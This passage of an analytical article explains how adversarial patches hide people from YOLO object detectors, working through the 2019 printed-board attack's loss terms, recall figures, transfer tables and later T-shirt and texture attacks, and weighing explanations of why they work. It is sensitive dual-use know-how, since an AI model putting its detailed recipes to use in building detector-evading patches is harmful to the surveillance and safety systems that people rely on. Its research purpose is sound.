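# Adversarial patches that hide people from single-stage object detectors, and how these attacks are explained

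## How a single-stage detector finds a person and how its decisions are pictured

An adversarial patch is a visible, confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a neural network fail. Older adversarial examples change every pixel of a picture slightly, whereas a patch changes only the pixels within its borders, by any amount, so an attacker can print it and hold it up to a camera. Such patches can hide people from object detectors, which are programs that draw labelled boxes around objects such as people and cars in an image. An attack that makes a detector miss an object that is present is called a hiding attack. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, hid people with a printed board about 40 cm square, and others have since put the pattern on T-shirts.

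Few dispute that these patches can work, but it is much less clear why. The researchers who made them have published heat maps, maps of detector scores and measurements of activity inside the network, and have drawn different explanations from this evidence. The patch may weaken the signs of a person, overwhelm them with other signals, or exploit what the detector has learned about surroundings. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the detector computes and what each kind of picture can show.

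### One image through YOLOv2

Many detectors used to work in steps. R-CNN, for instance, took about 2,000 regions per image from a separate algorithm and ran a classifier on each. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced these steps with YOLO, a single network that predicts every box and class probability from the full image in one pass, which is why it is called a single-stage detector. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced the second version, YOLOv2, which Thys and colleagues attacked and which is simple enough to follow by hand.

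Take a photograph scaled to 416 × 416 pixels, with one pedestrian in it. YOLOv2 passes it through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over the grids it receives and writes out new grids, one per filter, and now and then the resolution halves. By the end the grid is 32 times smaller than the input in each direction, which gives 13 × 13 cells. (Redmon and Farhadi wanted an odd number. Large objects tend to sit in the middle of a photograph, and an odd grid has a single middle cell to take charge of them.)

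Every cell proposes five boxes. Each starts from an anchor box, a stock width and height that Redmon and Farhadi obtained by clustering the boxes in their training data; compared with the hand-picked shapes of earlier detectors, more of the clusters were tall and thin, which suits pedestrians. That makes 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, whatever the image contains. For a network trained on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, each box comes with 25 numbers: four for position and size, one for objectness and 20 for the classes. The four raw position numbers $t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$ fix the box as follows:

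$$b_x=\sigma(t_x)+c_x,\qquad b_y=\sigma(t_y)+c_y,\qquad b_w=p_w e^{t_w},\qquad b_h=p_h e^{t_h}$$

Here $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the column and row of the cell, counted from zero at the top left, $p_w$ and $p_h$ are the width and height of the anchor box, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Suppose the pedestrian's centre is 200 pixels across and 240 pixels down. Dividing by 32 gives 6.25 and 7.5, so the centre falls in column 6, row 7, and a perfect prediction has $\sigma(t_x)=0.25$ and $\sigma(t_y)=0.5$. Because $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1, a cell can only predict boxes whose centres lie inside it. The relevant boxes for this pedestrian therefore come from one cell and perhaps its neighbours.

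The fifth number yields the objectness score, the detector's estimate that the box contains any object at all:

$$\sigma(t_o)\approx \Pr(\text{object})\times \text{IOU}(\text{box},\text{object})$$

IOU stands for intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A low objectness score can thus mean either that the box is empty or that it fits its object badly. The class scores are conditional, so $\Pr(\text{person}\mid\text{object})$ is the estimated probability that the object in the box is a person, given that the box contains an object.

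### From 845 boxes to one report

For each box the detector multiplies the two:

$$s_{\text{person}}=\sigma(t_o)\times\Pr(\text{person}\mid\text{object})$$

With an objectness score of 0.90 and a class score of 0.95 the pedestrian's best box ends up at 0.855. As Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, point out, an attacker can in theory make YOLO miss the person by lowering either factor. Cut the objectness score to 0.40 and the product is 0.38; cut the class score to 0.40 instead and it is 0.36. The loss that trains a hiding patch can target one factor, the other or the product. (Some detectors have no separate objectness score, and there the class score does both jobs.)

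The detector then drops every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Thys and colleagues used 0.4 for their recall figures. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) tested an unattacked YOLOv3, the next version of the network, at three thresholds. Its accuracy was 55.4% at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5. Whether a person counts as hidden therefore depends on the threshold. A person whose best box scores 0.3 is missed at a threshold of 0.4 but detected at 0.1. If a photograph shows no box, the reader can't tell whether the score fell just below the threshold or all the way to zero.

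Usually several boxes covering the same person pass the threshold, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the box with the highest score, discards all others whose IOU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes. A hiding patch therefore has to push the score of every box that covers the person below the threshold. If it lowered only the highest score, a box that would otherwise have been discarded would take the best box's place, and the person would still be detected.

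Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct, which usually means an IOU of at least 0.5 with a box drawn by a human annotator. Average precision (AP) is normally the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves from strict to lax, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead defines AP as precision averaged over classes at one fixed IOU limit. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it.

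AP is an awkward measure of a hiding attack because it can fall either when the detector misses people or when it reports objects that aren't there. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) note in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that a patch can lower AP just by causing many false detections on its own surface, while the detector still finds every real object. They therefore removed false detections that overlapped the patch before computing their scores. If a paper reports only a drop in AP and did not make this correction, the drop alone does not show that the patch hid anyone.

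### Three kinds of picture

An objectness map shows the objectness scores over the 13 × 13 grid. Each cell has five scores, one per anchor box, so the map shows either the scores for one chosen anchor box or the largest score in each cell. Thys and colleagues include such a map beside a map of class scores when they describe YOLOv2. Lee and Kolter plotted the confidence scores of the boxes in an attacked image before non-maximum suppression, to check that their patch acts on the candidate boxes. These pictures all show the detector's outputs, so they are good evidence of what an attack achieved and where in the image, but they don't show how the patch produced that effect inside the network.

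A feature map is the grid of values that one channel of a layer computes. The layers that Redmon and Farhadi added for detection have 1,024 channels each, so one such layer produces 1,024 feature maps for a single photograph, and an author who prints four of them has chosen which ones to show. The channels have no labels, and a bright region in a map is not necessarily evidence for anything, because later layers may multiply that channel by a negative weight.

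A saliency map is a different sort of object. It starts from one chosen output and assigns each region of the image a share of the responsibility for it. The best-known method in the patch literature is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for image classifiers and some other networks. One picks an output $y^c$, for instance the class score for "person", and a convolutional layer with feature maps $A^k$. Backpropagation gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every value in every feature map, that is, how fast the output would rise if that value rose a little. Averaging the gradient over the $Z$ positions of the grid gives one weight per channel:

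$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (this last operation is the ReLU):

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Enlarged to the size of the photograph, $L^c$ becomes the familiar overlay of red and blue.

In a simple example with two channels, the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. A cell on the patch has the values 4 and 1, so its heat is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell on the pedestrian's legs has the values 1 and 6, which gives 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the ReLU changes that to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only what raises the score. In a hiding attack, a region that lowers the person score therefore gets zero heat, the same as a region that has no effect on it.

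A classifier has one score per class for the whole image, whereas YOLOv2, trained on 20 classes, has 845 × 21 = 17,745 objectness and class scores. Grad-CAM can produce a heat map for any of them. Liang and colleagues chose the class score for "person", although the patch they examined came from a method that lowers objectness, and the heat maps for these two scores may differ.

The map also shows where the network finds evidence for a class, but little about how highly it scores that class. Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a cat and a dog until the classifier VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They count this as robustness, and it is useful for locating objects. But it also means that warm colors over a person behind a patch don't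 show that the network still scores the person highly.

### Three accounts of how a patch hides someone

*Feature suppression* is the hypothesis that the patch weakens the internal features that signal a person. If it is right, the channels that normally respond to heads, shoulders and legs should respond less to a person with the patch than to the same person carrying an ordinary board of the same size, even over parts of the body that the patch does not cover. The ordinary board is needed for comparison because any board hides some of the torso. Restoring the lost activity by hand should also restore the detection. Some attacks do target features deliberately. Nguyen and colleagues list a method called UEA that drives the features of foreground objects towards random values, though it alters the whole image and needs no patch. This does not show that a patch trained only on output scores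 works the same way.

*Attention capture* is the explanation that the patch produces a response so strong that the evidence for the person loses its effect, even though the features over the body may change little. If this is right, the response at the patch should be unusually large, and a saliency map should peak there. Reducing the patch's response inside the network, while leaving the body's response unchanged, should make the detector detect the person again.

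This idea goes back to *Adversarial Patch*, in which Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a sticker to fool image classifiers. They optimised its pixels so that, averaged over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, classifiers would give a high probability to a chosen class such as "toaster". VGG16 scored a photograph of a banana on a tabletop as 97% "banana", and as 99% "toaster" when the sticker was beside the banana. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster, as a control, was far less effective. Brown and colleagues argued that the patch works because it is "much more salient than objects in the real world", and a classifier must learn to pick out the most salient item, since a photograph may contain several things while its training label names only one.

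They introduced this explanation with the words "We believe", and they were right to be careful, because the experiments measured success rates but not salience, and the training objective did not include salience. The toaster control fits the explanation, but it would fit just as well if the patch merely packed more toaster evidence into the same area, unless that is all "salient" means. A survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), goes further. In a loosely worded passage, it calls the salience claim invalidated, contrasting it with LaVAN, a smaller patch that Karmon and colleagues built soon afterwards.

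Whether or not the explanation holds for classifiers, it does not carry over directly to detectors. A classifier's probabilities add up to one, so strong evidence for "toaster" must lower the probability of "banana". A detector scores 845 boxes and can report a toaster in one and a person in another, so classes do not compete across the whole image. Brown and colleagues recognised this and expected a detector to report a toaster patch as a toaster without affecting the rest of the image. *DPatch* (2018), an early attack on detectors, still appealed to salience, claiming that detection networks look for the most salient object in an image, which is a poor description of YOLO. Lee and Kolter more accurately wrote that Brown's attack relies partly on each image having only one class. But their own patch, which was trained against a detector, suppressed detections of objects far from the patch.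 Explaining a hiding attack by capture therefore requires identifying where in the detector the patch and the person compete. For a patch on the chest, an obvious candidate is the person's box, since the patch and the person both lie inside it and affect its score.

The *context account* instead attributes the weakness to the influence that image regions outside a box have on that box's scores. Redmon and colleagues, who made YOLO, presented this influence as a strength. They wrote that the network uses features from the entire image for each box, and credited this for YOLO mistaking background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, which could not draw on the larger scene. The part of the input image that can influence a given unit of the network is called the unit's receptive field. Saha and colleagues observe that in a deep detector the receptive fields of the final units span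 the whole image, so the score of a box in one corner can depend on pixels in the opposite corner. If the context account is right, a patch should keep working when it is moved off the body and out of the box, and should stop working when the box's score can no longer depend on pixels outside it. In its strict form, the account does not explain patches that people wear, because those patches sit inside the person's box.

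The accounts can also be true together. A strong response at the patch in one layer can reduce the person's features a few layers later through negative weights, so whether a study reports capture or suppression depends on which layer it examines. If the patch lies outside the box, the same process is also an effect of context. Saha and colleagues addressed this overlap by deleting the false detections at the patch, partly because they did not want their attack to succeed by making the patch the most salient object.

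### What a picture leaves open

A dark objectness map over an attacked person fits all three accounts equally well, because it shows only that the detector's scores are low, which is what the attacker optimised the patch to achieve. A saliency map that highlights the patch is also weak evidence for capture. The patch can only work through the network's response to it, so we should expect some activity there on any account. The highlighting may also relate to an output that has little to do with the failure.

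An explanation is faithful if it matches what the output depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by occlusion. They masked one part of an image after another, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and compared these changes with the heat map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of older methods, but the agreement was still loose.

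Occlusion is an intervention, a test that changes one part of the input or the network and measures whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. An intervention can show that an explanation is wrong, which a heat map alone cannot. But it can only help decide between explanations that predict different results. Liang and colleagues painted the pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores grey, and the detector then found most of the people it had missed. This is useful as a defence, and it shows that the heat map had found pixels that matter. It does little to show how the patch worked, because removing the cause of a failure should end the failure whether the patch had been suppressing features, capturing the response or exploiting context.

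Saha and colleagues ran a more discriminating test. They placed patches in a corner of the image, away from the objects to be hidden, and the mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.85% to 56.24%. They then trained a version in which every filter after the sixteenth layer covered a single cell, so that the later layers could no longer mix in information from neighbouring cells. Its mAP was 59.55% without the attack and 59.57% with it, so the effect had vanished, as expected under the context account. But the altered network was also a much worse detector even without the attack, and that could be why the patch had no effect. Even taken at face value, the result shows how the patch's influence reaches the person's features but not what it does to them.

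## The 2019 board that hid people from YOLOv2

Earlier printed attacks on object detectors targeted objects such as stop signs. A stop sign is always an octagon and usually red, and it is easy to calculate where a sticker should go. People differ in clothing, size and pose, they sometimes face away from the camera, and no spot on the body appears in the same place in every photograph. Thys and colleagues wanted a single pattern that would hide any person. Their board has been a standard point of comparison ever since, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among its baselines.

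### How the pattern comes about

Thys and colleagues froze every weight of a trained YOLOv2 and let the optimiser change only the pixels of the patch, which started as random values. Ordinary training instead adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the images.

Each round begins by running the detector on unpatched photographs of pedestrians to draw boxes around the people. The program pastes the current patch into the middle of each box and runs the detector on the altered photographs. A loss function turns the new scores into one number, which is high while the detector still finds people. Backpropagation then computes how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect that number, and the optimiser adjusts the pixels slightly to lower it before the next round.

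This procedure does not refer to how the network represents a person. The gradient runs through all the layers, so the optimiser can exploit anything in them that lowers the score. It produces a pattern that works but no record of what it exploited, so the explanation has to come from separate evidence.

A pasted pattern is not yet a board in front of a camera. Printing shifts the colours, the hand tilts the board, the camera adds noise and the light changes. So before each pasting the program rotates the patch by a small random angle, rescales it, adds random noise and alters its brightness and contrast. What the optimiser lowers is therefore an average over photographs $x$ and random transformations $t$:

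$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(P;x,t)\big]$$

A pattern that depended on one exact alignment of pixels would do well in one round and badly in the next, and the average would count against it. (Every transformation has to be differentiable, or the gradient could not get back to the patch.)

It is unclear how well such simulated changes match real ones. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested this with a different patch, of the kind Lee and Kolter designed, against YOLOv3 in an indoor scene. When they changed the hue of the scene with a coloured lamp, the detector reached an mAP of 0.40 despite the printed patch. When they imitated the same change digitally, it reached only 0.14, so the simulation made the patch look considerably stronger than it was. When they varied the brightness, the digital patch worked across the whole range, but the printed one stopped working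 once the light overexposed the image. If the same holds for the 2019 board, its scores on digitally altered photographs somewhat overstate its effectiveness.

### The three terms of the loss

The full loss has three parts, two of them weighted by constants that Thys and colleagues set by trial:

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

The last term does the attacking. In Thys and colleagues' most successful version it is simply the largest objectness score among all the candidate boxes:

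$$L_{obj}=\max(p_{obj,1},\,p_{obj,2},\,\dots,\,p_{obj,n})$$

If three boxes on a pedestrian have objectness scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the loss is 0.90 and only the first box contributes a gradient. Once its score falls to 0.84, the second box becomes the maximum and the optimiser starts lowering that one. Over many rounds all the high scores come down, as a hiding attack requires. The loss term also does not depend on class, so it would penalise a confident box around a bicycle just as much. The pattern specialises in people only because the program pastes it onto people.

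$L_{tv}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the patch:

$$L_{tv}=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{d_{\text{down}}^2+d_{\text{right}}^2}$$

Here $d_{\text{down}}$ and $d_{\text{right}}$ are the differences in value between a pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. The sum is zero for a patch of one flat colour and large for one that looks like television static. Including it pushes the optimiser towards smooth transitions, which is useful because a camera several metres away blurs fine detail, and an attack that relied on such detail would fail.

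$L_{nps}$, the non-printability score, compares each pixel with a set $C$ of colours that a common printer can produce, and adds the distance to the nearest one:

$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p\in P}\ \min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

If the printer could produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.6 would add 0.1 to the sum and a pixel of 0.9 would add nothing.

These two terms, $L_{tv}$ and $L_{nps}$, don't help deceive the detector, but they are at least partly responsible for the patch's soft, blotchy shapes and its colors. Those shapes and colors may therefore not reflect what YOLOv2 responds to.

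### What the recall figures measure

Thys and colleagues trained patches with three versions of the attacking term. One used the objectness score, one the class score for "person", and one the product of the two. They tested all three on the INRIA test set, 288 photographs that mostly show pedestrians at full length, using the same random transformations as in training. As a control, they pasted in a patch of random noise in the same way.

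| Patch on the person | Recall at threshold 0.4 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 94.02% |
| Minimises the class score | 77.58% | 82.08% |
| Minimises the product | 39.31% | 42.8% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% | 25.53% |

Thys and colleagues used the boxes that YOLOv2 drew on the clean photographs as the ground truth. The 100% in the first row follows from that choice and does not mean that YOLOv2 found every pedestrian. The other rows give the share of those detections that YOLOv2 still made with the patch present. If it had found 80 of 100 pedestrians in the clean photographs, a recall of 26.46% would mean that it still found about 21 of them. The count leaves out people YOLOv2 missed in the clean photographs and includes anything it mistook for a person there.

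This choice is sensible if the aim is to separate the patch's effect from the detector's ordinary weaknesses, and later work has kept it, including the 2026 paper by Yan and colleagues. But it favours the attacker in one respect, because the boxes that define success also determine where the patch goes. Every patch in the test therefore starts in the position it was trained for, whereas a person holding a board has to position it without the boxes.

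The noise patch measures how much recall the detector loses merely because something covers the torso. *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, the HEART library's guide for people who test detectors, warns about this effect. In the 2019 test, covering the torso with noise lowered recall by 12.86 points. The objectness patch lowered it by 73.54 points, which leaves about 61 points that occlusion does not explain. The class-score patch leaves less than 10.

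The drop in average precision from occlusion alone varies between papers, so an attack result means little without a control from the same experiment. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, also put random patches on the INRIA test images and ran YOLOv2, and got an average precision of 75.03%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, got 70.67%, while Thys and colleagues got 94.02%. All three groups used the detector's own boxes on the clean images as the ground truth, so the gap must come from other details of the set-up. The size of the pasted patch is an obvious candidate.

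Recall also counts several kinds of failure together. A person is counted as missed if the patch makes the box disappear, moves it too far from its old position, or changes its label. Thys and colleagues show example photographs in which the boxes are gone and report that the objectness patch hides the person in most cases, but they do not count each kind of failure separately.

### Two ways below the threshold

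Take the threshold of 0.4 and a pedestrian whose best box has a class score of 0.9. The detector drops the box when

$$\sigma(t_o)\times 0.9<0.4,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad \sigma(t_o)<0.444$$

If the objectness score starts at 0.9, the patch only has to cut it roughly in half. With a class score of 0.9, an objectness score of 0.50 gives a product of 0.45, which is above the 0.4 threshold, so the person is still detected. Lowering the objectness score to 0.42 brings the product down to 0.378, and the person is no longer detected. The same threshold applies to every class, and no class score can exceed 1, so an objectness score below 0.4 removes the box whatever class the detector assigns to it.

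Yan and colleagues object that when an attack targets only one score, the rest of the detector can compensate, for example by still placing the box accurately. They add loss terms against the position of the boxes and against non-maximum suppression, and in their tests the attack got weaker when they removed any of the terms. The added terms may well improve the attack, but the other parts of the detector can't keep a box with a score of 0.378, because the threshold removes it however well it fits.

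Unlike objectness, YOLOv2's class scores for each box are probabilities of mutually exclusive classes and add up to one. Thys and colleagues attacked a version trained on COCO, a dataset with 80 classes. Suppose the patch leaves objectness at 0.9 and lowers the "person" probability from 0.9 to 0.4. The person's score is now 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, below the threshold of 0.4, but the probabilities of the other 79 classes must add up to 0.6. If "teddy bear" has a probability of 0.5, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the detector reports a teddy bear where the person stands. The box would disappear only if no class had a probability of at least 0.444.

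According to Hu and colleagues, lowering the objectness score removes a detection, while lowering the class score changes it to another class, such as dog. In Thys and colleagues' experiments, the class-score attack tended to produce patches that the detector reported as some other COCO class. The best-known example, a patch that both people and the detector recognised as a teddy bear, came from minimising the product of the two scores, not the class score alone.

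Why would minimising the product end in a teddy bear, when lowering objectness alone works better? The paper does not explain it, but the derivative of the product suggests an answer. Write $o$ for objectness and $c$ for the class score:

$$\frac{\partial (o\,c)}{\partial o}=c,\qquad \frac{\partial (o\,c)}{\partial c}=o$$

While $c$ is 0.95, the gradient on objectness is almost at full strength. Once the pattern has begun to look like a teddy bear and $c$ has fallen to 0.1, the gradient is a tenth of what it would be if objectness were the only target. The optimiser has by then lowered the loss by reducing $c$, and reducing objectness as well would lower it only a little further.

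Chance may also explain some of the 13-point gap in recall between product and objectness. The detector compares the product with the threshold, so an ideal optimiser should do at least as well with the product as with objectness. Thys and colleagues report only one result per objective, and they note that slightly different parameters gave a visibly different patch. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports a mean average precision of 14.95%, with a standard deviation of 4.44 points, for three of its own patches that differed only in their starting points. Variation of this size is too small to explain the 51-point gap between class score and objectness.

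The discussion of the teddy bear is also the only place where the 2019 paper comes close to explaining the mechanism. Thys and colleagues write that the class "seemed to overpower" the class "person", which is essentially an attention-capture explanation. It is plausible here because the class probabilities within one box share a fixed total, so evidence for a teddy bear must lower the probability of "person". But the explanation does not extend to the patch that worked best, which targeted objectness. Objectness does not share a fixed total with a score for "nothing here", so a strong response at the patch would have to lower objectness by some other route, and might just as easily raise it, since a conspicuous board is itself an object.

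### Off centre, and on other detectors

Thys and colleagues noticed that when the objectness patch failed on the INRIA photographs, it was not aligned with the centre of the person. They attribute these failures to training, in which the patch only ever appeared in the middle of the bounding box. The printed board also had to be positioned correctly. They base their claims about the board on video footage and conclude that it "seems to work quite well", but they give no success rate.

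If a patch were weak to shifts only because it was trained without them, training with shifts should help. Hu and colleagues tested this with a natural-looking picture of a dog, optimised against YOLOv4-tiny, a small later version of the network. Unshifted, the patch lowered average precision to 8.67%. With random shifts at test time, average precision was 30.15%, and training with shifts left it at 31.63%. The supplement repeats the comparison with three patches per condition and finds almost no difference (34.75% and 34.48%). Their method confines the patch to pictures that an image generator can produce, and they suspect that this left too little freedom to find a more robust one. The result therefore does not refute the explanation that Thys and colleagues gave for their board, but it does show that a weakness to shifts can survive training against it.

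Neither group tested another possible reason. In YOLOv2, the cell that contains the centre of a person is responsible for proposing that person's box, and a patch in the middle of the box covers that cell's pixels. If the patch is moved sideways by more than a cell's width, 32 pixels, the cell covers the person's body again. It still receives information from the patch through its wide receptive field, but that may not be enough to hide the person. The patch's location would then be part of the mechanism, which would count against a strict context account, in which the pattern should not need to be in the box at all.

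Thys and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that their patches did not transfer well to completely different architectures such as Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. Huang and colleagues later used the 2019 method to train a patch on YOLOv2 and tested it on other detectors, including SSD, a single-stage detector outside the YOLO family. The table shows average precision on the INRIA test set.

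| Detector under test | Random noise | Patch trained on YOLOv2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 70.67% | 5.66% | 65.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 75.8% | 40.26% | 35.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 75.1% | 48.49% | 26.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 81.79% | 43.38% | 38.4 |
| SSD | 72.9% | 41.28% | 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 63.41% | 39.27% | 24.1 |

The patch affects Faster R-CNN much less than YOLOv2 but well more than noise does, so the attack does transfer, though not well. The two-stage design is not clearly the reason, because YOLOv4, a direct descendant of YOLOv2, resists the patch almost as well. The attack transfers better in the opposite direction, as a patch that Huang and colleagues trained on Faster R-CNN brought YOLOv2 down to 24.53%.

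These numbers need some caution because results for the 2019 patch differ between papers. Hu and colleagues report 39.41% for Faster R-CNN, close to the figure from Huang and colleagues, but for YOLOv4 they report 12.89% where Huang and colleagues report 48.49%. The comparison in Yan and colleagues is not a reliable way to settle the difference, because its row for the 2019 method appears to mix results for patches retrained on each detector with results for a transferred patch. Several entries in that row exactly match those in the two older papers.

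Partial transfer shows that the pattern exploits something separately trained networks share, along with much that is specific to YOLOv2. The shared part might be a way of representing torsos that the pattern disrupts, or a strong response to certain textures that the pattern contains, and the table would be the same in either case.

### What an objectness map can add

Thys and colleagues printed an objectness map of an ordinary image, taken from the YOLO project's documentation, but did not publish one for a person behind the board. Such a map is easy to predict because their loss is computed from it. If each cell shows the largest of its five scores, $L_{obj}$ is the value of the brightest cell. Training dims that cell, then whichever is brightest next, for as long as the optimiser makes progress. A dark map afterwards would confirm that the optimiser succeeded, which the recall table already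 shows.

The objectness map is still useful for showing what the attack does to the output. Viewed alongside a map of the class scores, it would distinguish hiding from relabelling. The teddy-bear patch should leave a bright cell in the objectness map with the wrong class, whereas the objectness patch should leave no bright cell. The map would also show whether the dark area stops at the edge of the person carrying the board or spreads to nearby people without one.

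They are also specific to a particular design. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes an attack on YOLOv10, which no longer has an objectness score to map. The attack lowers the confidence scores for "person" instead. A map of those scores would be circular in the same way, because it would show the quantity that the loss was written to reduce.

What the map leaves out becomes clear one step further back. As Redmon and Farhadi describe the network, its last layer is a 1 × 1 convolution over 1,024 feature maps. For a given cell and anchor box, the raw objectness value is therefore a weighted sum of the 1,024 values in that one cell, plus a constant:

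$$t_o=b+\sum_{k=1}^{1024}w_k A^k_{ij}$$

A simplified version has two channels and $b=0$. The first channel responds to bodies and has a weight of +1; the second responds to some texture and has a weight of −1. For a pedestrian without a board, the channel values are 4.0 and 1.8, so $t_o=2.2$ and the objectness score is $\sigma(2.2)=0.90$. A patch that lowers the body channel to 1.5 and leaves the texture channel unchanged gives $t_o=-0.3$ and an objectness score of 0.43. Multiplying by a class score of 0.9 gives 0.38, and the detector misses the person. A different patch that leaves the body channel at 4.0 but raises the texture channel to 4.3 produces the same scores, so the detector misses the person in that case too.

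The first patch works by feature suppression, and the second by attention capture, which leaves the evidence for the body intact but outweighs it. Their objectness maps are identical in this cell because different values can produce the same sum. Under the context account, either change could also have started in a neighbouring cell, since the layers just before the last one use 3 × 3 filters. Determining which of these happened with the 2019 board would require comparing the 1,024 values for the same person with the board and with a board of noise. Thys and colleagues measured only the final output.

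## Printed clothing, real cameras and newer detectors

After 2019, researchers printed hiding patterns on shirts and dresses, filmed them under coloured lamps and trained them against newer detectors. Most recorded only the detector's output, so their work does not provide the internal comparison missing for the 2019 board. Their results are still relevant to how the attack works, because each change of fabric, light or detector removes something the attack may have depended on.

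### From a board to a whole garment

Unlike a flat board, a shirt wrinkles when its wearer moves, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) began by measuring the wrinkles in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. They filmed a person in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard, located the corners of the squares in each frame, and fitted a thin plate spline to their movement. This is a smooth warp that combines an overall shift and stretch with local bending. During training they applied such warps to the pattern, along with changes in angle, brightness and noise like those Thys and colleagues had used. The attacking term in their loss lowered the highest box probability among the boxes labelled "person", which is similar to the loss Thys and colleagues used.

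Against YOLOv2, the attack had a success rate of 74% in digital tests and 57% in physical ones. The 2019 patch, printed on a T-shirt, reached 18%. The two patterns also differ in their training images and in how they allow for printed colours, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the cloth model. Xu and colleagues provide a better control, a second shirt trained without the spline, and report that its success rates were also low. The cloth model therefore probably matters.

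The ranking depends on the test, though. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, pasted both patterns onto INRIA photographs with random changes in rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. The 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 32.87%, the T-shirt pattern only to 75.04%. (They had copied the T-shirt pattern out of the paper, and Xu and colleagues had trained it on their own videos, so this figure may well undersell it.)

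A board or a shirt print works only while it faces the camera. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) addressed this by covering the whole garment in a texture designed so that any local part should hide the wearer. The method trains on random crops of the texture, whose opposite edges join up, so a crop that runs past one edge continues at the other.

Cheng and colleagues recropped several patterns in this way and tested them again. The detector's average precision barely changed for the texture, going from 36.52% to 36.93%. For the 2019 patch it rose from 32.87% to 81.89%, not far below the figure of about 96% for a patch of random noise. Recropping keeps the colours and most of the small shapes but moves them to new places. If the 2019 patch worked only because the network responds strongly to its texture, recropping should have weakened it much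 less, so the arrangement of the pieces or their position on the body must matter too.

The same team also masked parts of each pattern. The table shows YOLOv2's average precision, so a low number means a strong attack.

| Pattern on the person | Nothing masked | 10% masked | 30% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 96.09% | 96.38% | 95.52% |
| 2019 patch | 32.87% | 51.47% | 74.72% |
| Whole-garment texture | 36.52% | 51.72% | 86.88% |
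| DePatch | 20.06% | 22.35% | 45.90% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the parts of the older patterns depend on one another, which they call self-coupling. The texture is puzzling because any crop of it works, yet holes in it bring back most of the detections. It may need an unbroken stretch of a certain size, or the edges of the holes may add signals of their own. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Cheng and colleagues trained their own pattern, DePatch, with random blocks missing, and it keeps most of its effect when they mask a tenth of it. So a hiding pattern does not have to be intact to work. The older ones are fragile because their training did not reward parts that work alone.

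### Size, position and angle

In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) varied the properties of a patch one at a time. Their patch is meant to make YOLOv3 miss every object in an image, including objects the patch does not touch. They compared each attacked image with the same image carrying a plain white patch in the same place, so that objects missed only because a patch covers them do not count as successes. If the detector finds eight objects with the white patch and two with the adversarial one, the success rate for that image is $1-2/8=75\%$.

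Larger patches worked better, as expected under any explanation of the attacks. On a small set of eight images, patches less than 60 pixels wide stayed below 50%, while a patch 100 pixels wide, which covers 5.78% of the image, exceeded 90%. Starting the optimiser from black, white, grey or noise made no clear difference. Ten runs that differed only in random seed varied by up to 3.75 percentage points.

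A patch trained and tested in the centre of the image had a success rate of 95%, but the rate fell to around 18% when Pavlitskaya and colleagues moved the patch by a single pixel.

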